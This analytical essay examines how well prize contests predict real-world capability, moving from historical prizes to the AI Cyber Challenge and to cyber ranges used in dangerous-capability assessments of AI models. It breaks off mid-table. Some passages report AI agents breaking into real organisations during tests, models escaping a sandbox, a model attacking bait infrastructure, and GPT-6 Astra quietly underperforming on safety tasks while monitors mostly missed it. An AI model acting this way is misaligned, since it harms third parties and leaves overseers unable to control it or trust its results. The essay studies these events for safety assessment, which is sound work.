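A prize may reward the wrong work even if its scoring is perfectly reliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers by their students' test results. Critics expect teachers paid this way to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, because standardised tests don't measure them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right, and that when important work is hard to measure, a fixed wage may be better than a bonus for the part that is easy to measure.

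The economist George Baker devised a measure of this problem, which Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, explains with two tasks. Let f₁ and f₂ be the value that a unit of effort on each task creates, and let g₁ and g₂ be the points that it earns. Then

alignment = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) ÷ (√(f₁² + f₂²) × √(g₁² + g₂²))

This is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of numbers. It is 1 when points are proportional to value and 0 when the rewarded effort creates no value.

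Suppose a team can work on repairing flaws or on making its system cheap and easy to run. Each unit of effort is worth 4 to users if it goes into repair and 3 if it goes into ease of use. For each task, the burden on the team is half the square of the effort it puts in. If the contest gives points only for repair, the alignment is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. With the best prize size, the team puts four units into repair and none into ease of use. Users gain 16 and the team's burden is 8, for a net value of 8. The next table compares this with other scoring rules, each with its own best prize size.

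| Points for repair | Points for ease of use | Alignment | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 12.5 |

Giving both tasks equal points works almost as well as the ideal scoring rule. Leaving a task out does much more damage than weighting it roughly. DARPA paid separately for some of the work its scoring left out. After the final, it added $1.4 million for teams that built their technology into real software for critical infrastructure, about a sixth of what the top three teams had won in total.

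The example probably understates the problem, because it assumes that work on one task doesn't make the other harder. Real teams have limited time, so a large prize for repair may also draw them away from work they would have done without any reward.

Gibbons also warns against choosing a measure because it correlates with what the sponsor values. A company's earnings and share price both rise in a boom, but a manager paid only for earnings has a reason to neglect long-term investment. Similarly, test scores might track usefulness well among existing security tools, because skilled teams tend to build tools that do well on both, but track it less well once the highest score wins $4 million.

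### What prizes have achieved

Some of the most detailed evidence that prizes encourage invention comes from farm machinery. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied a century of competitions held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839, in which 15,032 inventions competed and the judges made 1,986 awards. Prizes attracted more entries and were followed by more patents in the same field. Between 1856 and 1872 the society rotated prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, which makes it less likely that it was choosing fields that were already booming. The effects of cash prizes and the gold medal were larger in those years.

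Medals had more effect than money. The cash covered on average only about a third of a winning machine's price, but a medal was good advertising. The society could also withhold a medal, as its judges did in 1877, when none of the machines entered for binding sheaves of corn worked well enough to win gold. They awarded the medal a year later to an improved version of one of them. Because the judges were willing to withhold it, the medal is evidence that the machine worked, which first place in a ranking may not be.

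The size of a prize is also a poor guide to how much effort went into winning it. Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, used observation, interviews and surveys to study a $10 million competition for highly efficient cars. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered, and together they spent far more than the prize money. Three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many teams said that winning was not an important motive and mentioned publicity, new markets and fun. A low score from such a team may only mean that it wanted something else from the contest. The organisers also had to change the rules during the competition, splitting it into two divisions and adding two races.

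The evidence on the number of entrants fits the theory fairly well. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, examined 9,661 software contests and found that more rivals reduce everyone's incentive to make an effort but raise the chance that somebody finds an exceptional solution. The higher chance of an exceptional solution matters more when nobody knows in advance what a good solution looks like.

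Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 755 programming contests that had assigned 2,775 contestants to their rivals at random. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A larger field can therefore widen the gap between the leaders and the rest even if no one's ability changes.

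The Netflix Prize is the best-known case of a winning entry that its sponsor didn't use. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations. The team that won in 2009 combined hundreds of predictive models. FlowingData (2012) quotes Netflix's explanation that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of putting the winning entry into service. The company's business had also changed by then.

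The contest was still useful to Netflix. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million Challenge* reports that two algorithms from an earlier stage went into service, after engineers adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and to include new ratings as they arrived. The contest had scored accuracy on a fixed set of data, so entrants had no reason to solve either problem. A prize-winning security system would probably need similar work, and a simpler entry may be the better purchase.

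None of these cases fully shows what would have happened without the prize. *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the research, treats this as the central difficulty in evaluating prizes. Challenge Works (2026), which organises prizes, acknowledges that systematic evidence of their causal effect is "still emerging". The agricultural study comes closest, because of the rotation. The AI Cyber Challenge offers no similar comparison, and language models were improving quickly anyway, so the prize money can't be credited with everything the finalists built.

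### Who stays away

Who enters a competition depends partly on what winners have to give up. The Royal Society of Arts in London began offering prizes for inventions in the 1750s, but refused them to anyone who had patented the invention. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan (2017) matched several thousand of the society's awards with patent records and found that people with commercially valuable inventions typically took out patents and ignored the prizes. Between 1754 and 1782 the society awarded only about a third of the 5,932 prizes it offered, and it eventually called its efforts "futile". The agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize, which may partly explain why its competitions worked better.

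DARPA required finalists to publish their code and made this a condition of accepting the prizes, which was closer to the Royal Society of Arts' rule. This helped defenders, who could then use the systems for free. But a company with a valuable tool for finding flaws would have had to give it to its competitors. The condition didn't deter the security companies Trail of Bits and Theori, which were both among the finalists, but nobody knows how many others it kept out.

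People who can find serious flaws can also earn money from bug bounties. Forty bounties of $100,000 would equal the first prize in the final, and the finder could keep the system and go on using it. Most flaws earn far less, so the contest was probably the better choice for an ordinary research group. The choice is different for somebody with an unusually good system, or with a buyer who wants to exploit flaws in secret. Such a buyer pays for flaws that nobody else knows about, and a public contest would make those flaws worthless to the buyer.

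Government hacking units have even less reason to enter, because a good performance would show other countries what they can do. The leading AI developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, did not compete in the final either, because they were supplying the teams with technical support and model credits. The result therefore shows what others could build with their models, but not what the developers could have built themselves.

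A group's absence from a contest is evidence about its ability only if highly capable groups and others enter at different rates, and it can suggest strength as well as weakness. Suppose that 30 of 100 security groups are highly capable, and that 20% of these enter a contest, compared with 50% of the rest. Then 24 capable groups and 35 others stay away, so 41% of the absent groups are highly capable, compared with 30% of all groups. In this invented example, absence is slight evidence of strength. Palisade Research invited nine start-ups to its contests, and none took part. They may have been hiding good agents or bad ones, or they may have been too busy to enter.

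The winner's score tends to overestimate the winner's own ability, because of luck, and to underestimate the best ability anywhere, because some capable teams don't enter. These errors don't cancel out, since they affect different claims. A claim that some secret system is much better than the winner needs separate evidence, such as an attack that no public system could have carried out.

Defenders of prizes reply that contests also reach people no evaluator would have thought to hire. Karim Lakhani, who worked on both studies of software contests, told Xconomy (2009) that sponsors often cannot know beforehand who the best solvers are, so it makes sense to announce the problem to everybody. Entrants in the car competition included families, high-school teams and start-ups. In the 1850s, established manufacturers of farm machinery complained that the prizes encouraged too much competition.

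This is a good reason to hold open contests, especially to find out whether something is possible, since one success from an unknown entrant is enough to show that it is. It helps a risk assessor less if they want to know the most a well-funded attacker could do. Extra hobbyists and students make the field more varied, but they can't stand in for a government agency with a large budget and years of private research.

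## Whether later events bore out contest results

Testing whether contest results predict anything requires waiting to see what happens afterwards. About two decades have passed since DARPA's driverless vehicle races, ten years since the Cyber Grand Challenge, and little more than one year since the AI Cyber Challenge.

### From a desert race to driverless taxis

DARPA held its first race for driverless vehicles in March 2004, on a desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, none of the 15 finalists completed it, and the $1 million prize went unclaimed. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. DARPA (2014) reports that 195 teams had entered. The 2007 Urban Challenge took place in a staged city, where vehicles had to merge, park and get through junctions in traffic. Six of the 11 finalists finished, which DARPA regards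 as proof that vehicles could drive themselves in cities.

A vehicle crossed a desert by itself within 19 months of the 2004 race, although that race could have suggested that this was decades away. The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, did not mean that driverless taxis were close. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Alphabet's taxi company Waymo served 14 cities in September 2026, almost 19 years after that race. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day.

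One likely reason for the long wait is that a taxi has to succeed on every trip, and a race shows only that a vehicle can succeed once. Nearly half the finalists in 2007 failed to finish. Even if only one in 10,000 of Waymo's rides in California went wrong, about five would fail each day. A taxi service also has to make money, which no race tested. Hubbard points out that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles in California without a passenger.

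Some people also remember the races as more successful than they were. The host of *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, produced by ForAllSecure, the company behind Mayhem, says that all but one vehicle finished in 2005 and that every vehicle did in 2007. Both statements are wrong and make progress look much faster and more complete than it was.

### After the Cyber Grand Challenge

The same host says the 2016 final "showed the world what's coming", meaning autonomous adversaries. A member of Mayhem's team, interviewed in the same episode, was more careful about dates and thought DARPA was good at spotting technologies a decade or two ahead.

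That forecast has held up fairly well for attack. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). That was nine years after the final, although earlier attacks of this kind may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further misuse of its models, including for cyber operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

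Autonomous defence was slower to arrive. In 2023 DARPA launched a second contest with much the same purpose, because it still saw a growing need for tools that find and repair flaws automatically. The design of the first contest helps to explain the delay. According to the Mayhem team member, the organisers wanted to compare teams' search methods, not how well their tools handled the quirks of Linux, so the simplified operating system spared teams a lot of "menial work". This made the contest fairer and easier to enter. But a company that wants to protect ordinary computers has to do that work, and the 2016 result did not indicate how long it would take.

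Mayhem, a university research project in 2014, became a commercial product. Its team leader, Alex Rebert, recalls that the contest paid for two years of development. Expertise also carried over, since Tyler Nighswander, who was on the winning team in 2016, was on Theori's team in 2025.

Between the 2016 and 2025 finals, the technology changed more than the people did. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast about the second contest, DARPA office director Kathleen Fisher recalls that entrants first expected traditional program analysis to win and were surprised by how much language models added. The 2016 final therefore identified a job that machines would later be able to do, before one of the main tools for it existed. The older tools were still useful, since plain fuzzing could find more than half of the flaws planted for the 2025 final.

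### How many real flaws the AI Cyber Challenge found

The AI Cyber Challenge included a small field test, because its systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal they found one, in the database engine SQLite3, according to DARPA (2024). Totals for the final differ. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of OSTIF, gives 27. OSTIF is the open-source security organisation that arranged for engineers to check the flaws and report them to the software's maintainers.

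None of the three accounts explains why the figures differ, but they describe different stages of the work. DARPA announced its figure while disclosure to maintainers was still under way. Zhang and colleagues had the organisers' database. Woeste's 27 are the issues engineers could reproduce after several rounds of testing with the teams. The total also depends on whether similar mistakes are counted as one flaw or several. For example, five of the planted flaws in the shadowsocks project were the same mistake on different lines of one function.

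Twenty-seven is probably the best count of real bugs, but not all of them were security flaws. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java document library, tell users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so they don't treat an exception as a vulnerability. Google's OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27, which was still unfixed. Woeste does not say how many were left after such exclusions.

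The real flaws also give a rough indication of whether success with planted flaws carries over to real ones. The systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or 80%. By Zhang and colleagues' count, they patched 12 of the 25 real ones, or 48%. If each flaw were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but several real flaws came from the same project, so the evidence is weaker than that. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for the 12 real flaws in Java and none for the six in C, although DARPA had reported similar success in both languages for planted flaws.

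Some projects fixed their bugs before anyone reported them. Woeste thinks this happened because the teams had already given their fuzzing harnesses to the projects, and the harnesses found the same bugs again. If so, ordinary fuzzing could find those bugs once somebody had written a harness, and the rest of the cyber reasoning system deserves less of the credit.

### What the teams found next

DARPA offered an extra $1.4 million in prizes for work on real software, which allowed a larger test. By its end in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage tool Redis, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000, which is exactly $10,000 per flaw, although Cybersecurity Dive describes $10,000 as the limit per project.

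This result came only seven months after the final, and it supports the claim that such systems can find flaws that nobody planted. It does not show that the contest entries could have done so unchanged, because the teams had to adapt them to accept a wider range of software and to write reports for people instead of data for a scoring program.

The team that came fourth has published the most detail about its later work. By February 2026, it had listed 62 flaws that its system, FuzzingBrain, found in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of these and fixed 36. The team rated four as critical and 18 as high in severity. It reports a false alarm rate below 5%, but this relies on its own checks, and maintainers had not yet confirmed 19 of the 62 flaws. Two of the six findings in the printing system CUPS also seem, from their names, to be mistakes in test programs rather than in CUPS itself.

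The campaign depended heavily on FuzzingBrain's use of a language model to write new harnesses, a skill that the contest did not test because it supplied the harnesses. People chose the targets, and the fuzzers typically ran for more than 20 hours on each, compared with limits of six or 12 hours in the final. The 62 flaws are therefore good evidence of what the team and its tools could achieve together, but weaker evidence of what the system could have found without human help.

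*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of FuzzingBrain found 36 of the 40 flaws (90%) planted in the final's C projects. The researchers built this version after the final, when they could already know what the planted flaws were, so the 90% isn't a score on fresh tasks. They also used it to find flaws in current software, but the paper gives inconsistent counts. The abstract reports 29 previously unknown flaws in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed, while the introduction reports 41 in 19.

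### What slowed adoption

At the award ceremony, the contest's programme manager, Andrew Carney, told software developers, "There's no excuse not to use this flavor of automation." Many organisations have not adopted it. When Cybersecurity Dive interviewed the finalists in 2026, Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure to look for flaws.

Nighswander gave several reasons. Some companies did not understand how the system would work in their environment, and some thought their own security staff were good enough. Others were interested but could not get permission, which he considered the biggest obstacle. Infrastructure companies also run heavily customised equipment, which makes patches hard to test or even install.

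The contest had removed most of these difficulties. Its organisers supplied source code, harnesses and a standard way to build each program, and no entrant had to persuade a customer. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to examine medical devices, because the devices' software usually comes as compiled code. The 2016 contest had used compiled code, so in this one respect it was closer to what hospitals needed. Trail of Bits reports that its partnership with the US health department has led to many repairs, but this falls far short of a health official's hope after the final that ransomware attacks on hospitals would become "a thing of the past".

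The AIxCC final was a fairly good guide to what the systems could find, but it did not show how quickly anyone would adopt them. Zhang and colleagues point out that open-source maintainers need access to language models, standard ways to connect the systems to their projects, and a procedure for turning a machine's finding into an accepted patch. Diecks's *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* describes how the Open Source Security Foundation took over the OSS-CRS software to make the finalists' systems usable in practice.

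### What newer models do outside contests

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could secure their software. Anthropic described the model as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares that description with the public evidence.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index. Several of the benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks, and most test whether a model can exploit a flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. In Anthropic's tests on real software, Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into control of a program, which earlier models could rarely do. For exploitation, test scores and performance on real software therefore rose together,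 although Anthropic ran the tests on real software itself.

The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an organisation that searches far more will find more flaws even if the new model is no better than the old one. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of more searching from the effect of a better model. It thinks the model's main practical advantages may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

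Field results also depend on whether others have already searched the code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to search its code when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools, but the same model might have found dozens of flaws in a program that nobody had searched. A count of new flaws is therefore an imperfect measure of ability. As good tools spread, later tools could find fewer new flaws even if they are better.

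### When test agents reached real companies

During 2026, AI agents working on capture-the-flag tasks accidentally broke into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a later assessment. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

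These incidents are unusually direct evidence about whether skill at capture-the-flag tasks carries over to real systems, because the same agents pursued the same kind of task against targets that nobody had prepared for them. In the first three incidents, Claude needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. The incidents show that the skill can be useful outside capture-the-flag tasks.

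In two of the incidents, Claude broke into a real company's system after failing to reach the fictional target. A scoreboard would presumably have recorded those runs as failures despite the break-ins.

Six runs out of 141,006 is not a success rate, because most of those agents never tried to attack a real system. The victims were not typical either, as one model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. A contest gives every entrant the same targets, but a criminal who will accept any victim can search for the weakest. A contest score may therefore underestimate an agent's chance of breaking into at least one of many organisations, and overestimate its chance against a particular one with good defences.

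OpenAI's models used a more advanced technique. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

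Anthropic's tests were worse at predicting how its models would behave than what they could do. The company at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had shown bias in reasoning about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Its testing before release had not predicted misbehaviour this severe. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had. But they took those actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

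### Direction, timing and the missing correlation

Technology has developed in the direction that DARPA's contests pointed. Vehicles now drive themselves in cities, AI carries out attacks, and automated systems find and repair flaws in important software. This record is weaker evidence for the contests' predictive value than it seems, because DARPA chooses problems that it already expects technology to solve, and then pays people to solve them. Nobody finished the 2004 race and six vehicles finished the 2007 race, but the same driverless taxis followed both. A contest result is not evidence that a technology will arrive if the technology would have arrived whatever the result.

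The contests were a much worse guide to timing. Self-driving cars took up to 19 years after the Urban Challenge to become a service in 14 cities, while the AI Cyber Challenge finalists took only seven months to find 83 real flaws. The prediction about finding flaws was far more modest, and the AI Cyber Challenge had used real software from the start. Software is also easy to copy, and a bug finder that fails on one project can be run on the next. Progress was slow again where people had to trust the system with something important, as in hospitals and power companies. This explanation is plausible, but there are too few cases to establish it as a rule.

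Comparing teams within one contest would test predictive validity better than comparing contests. If the scores are informative, teams that did well in the final should find more flaws afterwards. Woeste gives later totals for three of the seven finalists.

| Team | Final score | Flaws proved in the final | Flaws found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 25 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 62 |
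| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 22 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the teams in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation between the teams' scores in the final and the number of flaws they found later is 0.5. It is −0.5 when the number of flaws each team proved in the final is used instead of its score. Three teams are too few for either figure to mean anything. The later totals also reflect how much time each team spent, which projects it chose and which language models it used, all of which differed between teams.

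Carney said the scoreboard accurately reflected how the systems performed in the contest, but was "not an accurate representation of their potential or even capability today". Testing this would require running all seven systems on the same unfamiliar projects with the same budget and counting the flaws that maintainers confirm. With only seven systems, the correlation between those counts and the contest scores would have to be above about 0.75 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

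## Using contest results to judge dangerous capability

Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer has to judge whether it could give an attacker enough help to cross a threshold, usually one the developer has published. The developer has to make this judgement, called a dangerous-capability assessment, without waiting several years to find out what the model's test scores meant. If the model is over the threshold, the developer should add protections, restrict access or hold the model back.

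A model's cyber skills are dangerous only if they give attackers help they don't already have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and then to look for bottlenecks that AI could remove. Suppose a criminal gang can use published exploits but has nobody who can find new flaws. A model could remove that bottleneck by finding zero-days, but not by solving encryption puzzles. A contest result is therefore relevant only if the tasks resemble work that real attackers find difficult.

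Attackers may simply lack time and staff. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An easy contest that agents finish in minutes may be better evidence of this kind of harm than a hard one that they fail.

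### Three developers' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a top level called "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity, and build working exploits for them, in many hardened critical systems in real use.
2. Told only the broad goal, it can work out new attack strategies against hardened targets and carry them through from start to finish.

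OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert-led tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the two conditions, neither of which is a score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days. In the expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. OpenAI's account mentions no contest results.

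Google DeepMind organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Cyber is one of three kinds of misuse the framework covers, along with weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) says it starts with early-warning evaluations, then makes a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with little outside accountability.

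Anthropic has changed its approach most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy set required protections for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide them in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Much of the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers risk reports and their review by outsiders. It was the fifth version in less than five months, so anyone who describes a model as "below the threshold" should say which version they mean.

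Under all three policies, people weigh several kinds of evidence, and a contest result can be only part of it. Contests are also nearly useless for one of the questions OpenAI asks, which is whether a model might attack something without authorisation, because a scoreboard records only whether the entrant captured the flag. OpenAI tested this by giving models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and leaving the surrounding security infrastructure open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

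### How weak scaffolds hid ability

Under-elicitation has produced some very large underestimates of capability. One group of researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's success on CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 100% for buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% for more advanced memory flaws, as Petrov and Volkov point out. On InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o, but another group reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work.

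If a developer had set its threshold for dangerous capability at 50% on InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o would have scored below it at first, but the same model would have exceeded it five weeks later. Some of the gain on buffer overflows came only from allowing more attempts, but a real attacker can usually try again.

The problem persists, although those models are long out of date. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that when the consultancy Booz Allen first tested the models, only Claude Mythos completed a break-in to a live network. A cheap scaffold then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. Booz Allen could expect to profit from the extra spending on this kind of technology that it urges on the US government, but the scaffold's effect fits the earlier cases.

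A model may also hold back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra quietly underperformed on some of OpenAI's safety research tasks and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

Recording the best score after each week of elicitation gives assessors a rough idea of how much ability they have failed to draw out. If the score is still rising at the deadline, the final figure is a poor estimate of what a patient attacker could achieve.

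### Paying outsiders to find what a model can do

Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for outsiders who get the best performance out of AI on a given task. In-house testers may share the same blind spots, and outsiders will try other approaches. Their first contest, AI vs. Humans, had a prize pool of $7,500. Organisers already hold hundreds of capture-the-flag contests a year, so Petrov and Volkov think modest funding for AI tracks would be enough to keep policymakers up to date.

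The $7,500 was a small part of the real cost. The makers of CAI, the top agent, spent about 500 hours on it, which would come to $25,000 at $50 an hour, although they presumably wanted the agent for other purposes too.

The first contest is also weak evidence that outsiders are better at elicitation, because Palisade Research's own off-the-shelf entry did as well as CAI. Cyber Apocalypse is stronger evidence for the proposal, because CAI solved four times as many tasks as Palisade's best entry.

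Recruitment was the main weakness. Palisade invited nine start-ups, three researchers and two AI developers. One researcher and one developer took part, but none of the start-ups did. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the start-ups either had no need to prove themselves in public or had already done so through bug bounties. A larger prize might have attracted them. But the start-up that made CAI entered without an invitation, and a test open only to chosen experts would have excluded it.

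A more serious objection is that a bounty pays people to build better hacking agents. The NCSC's November warning lends some support to this objection. Martin reports that the attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models. Bounty organisers could keep the winning scaffolds secret, but then outsiders could not check the result. Much of this software would exist without bounties, so the added risk depends on how much better the winning agents are than what attackers can already download.

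An agent may find a real flaw during a test, as Astra did twice. If the organisers publish the logs before the maintainers have fixed the flaw, they reveal it to attackers.

The hardest problem is giving contestants access to the relevant model. Assessors most need to know what an unreleased model can do with its safeguards off, and a developer cannot easily give that model to strangers. OpenAI, for example, at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Bounties are therefore better suited to checking a past decision about a released model than to making that decision.

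### Contests and cyber ranges

Assessors often test unreleased models on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges in which an agent must complete a chain of steps, starting from first access to the network.

| | Typical open contest | Typical cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the agents | Many independent teams | The evaluator |
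| Number of runs | One | As many as the budget allows |
| What the evaluator compares the result with | Human teams | Other models |
| Task | Separate problems | One long attack |
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Rarely possible | Possible |

A test on a cyber range is closer to what a threshold such as OpenAI's describes, because the agent has to plan an attack and recover from mistakes. Repeated runs also separate ability from luck, which a one-off contest can't do. But there is usually no human result for comparison, and an evaluator with a weak scaffold will underestimate every model.

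Live opponents are also often missing. AISI acknowledged in its trends report that its ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. The collegiate defence contests are more realistic in this respect.

### The December 2026 result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a way into earlier ranges, but it left none in this one and had security experts review the design.

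*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as a company network with three separate Windows domains, for general business, administration and research. Its defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic protection on individual machines. Each model started with a Kali Linux machine on the network and no login details for the Windows systems. Its goal was to obtain the hash, a scrambled form, of the password for the research domain's main administrator. That hash would give the model control of the domain's Windows computers.

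| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians are a better guide to typical performance. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but as Thesis9 notes, building a network is a different task from breaking into one. Nobody has reported how long skilled people would take to break in.

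The models' methods surprised AISI as much as the score did. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. No model had done this in AISI's earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy range, which luck can't plausibly explain. At the 95% confidence level, this implies that the model would succeed on this range at least about 74% of the time. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how reliably the model can break into other hardened networks.

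The conditions limit the result in several ways:

- AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but it doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, and it has other layers of protection behind that.
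- No person or AI was watching the network and responding to attacks. The result is therefore no evidence that the models could avoid detection, or stay inside a network once someone had noticed them.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers that faced outwards. Thesis9 compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.
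- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Some of these conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and a larger network with careless users would give an attacker more ways in. Zorz adds that AISI expects that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

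### Whether the result supports "Critical"

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The relevant condition for that rating is the second, which covers new attack strategies against hardened targets.

The evidence is strong for most of the claim. The models received only the goal, and they developed new techniques to reach it. "Hardened" also seems fair, despite the missing updates and the disabled security feature. The evidence is weaker for "from start to finish", because the router mistake let the models skip the first stage of the attack. Thesis9 reports that AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which should show how much skipping that stage mattered.

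The rating doesn't depend on Zero Energy, because OpenAI had given it to GPT-6 Astra three months earlier, based on the company's own tests against real browsers and operating systems. Those tests are mainly evidence about the first condition and the range is evidence about the second, but meeting either condition is enough for the rating. AISI added a compatible conclusion from a government body, reached with a test that OpenAI had not designed.

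Another outside test gives a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports these success rates on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
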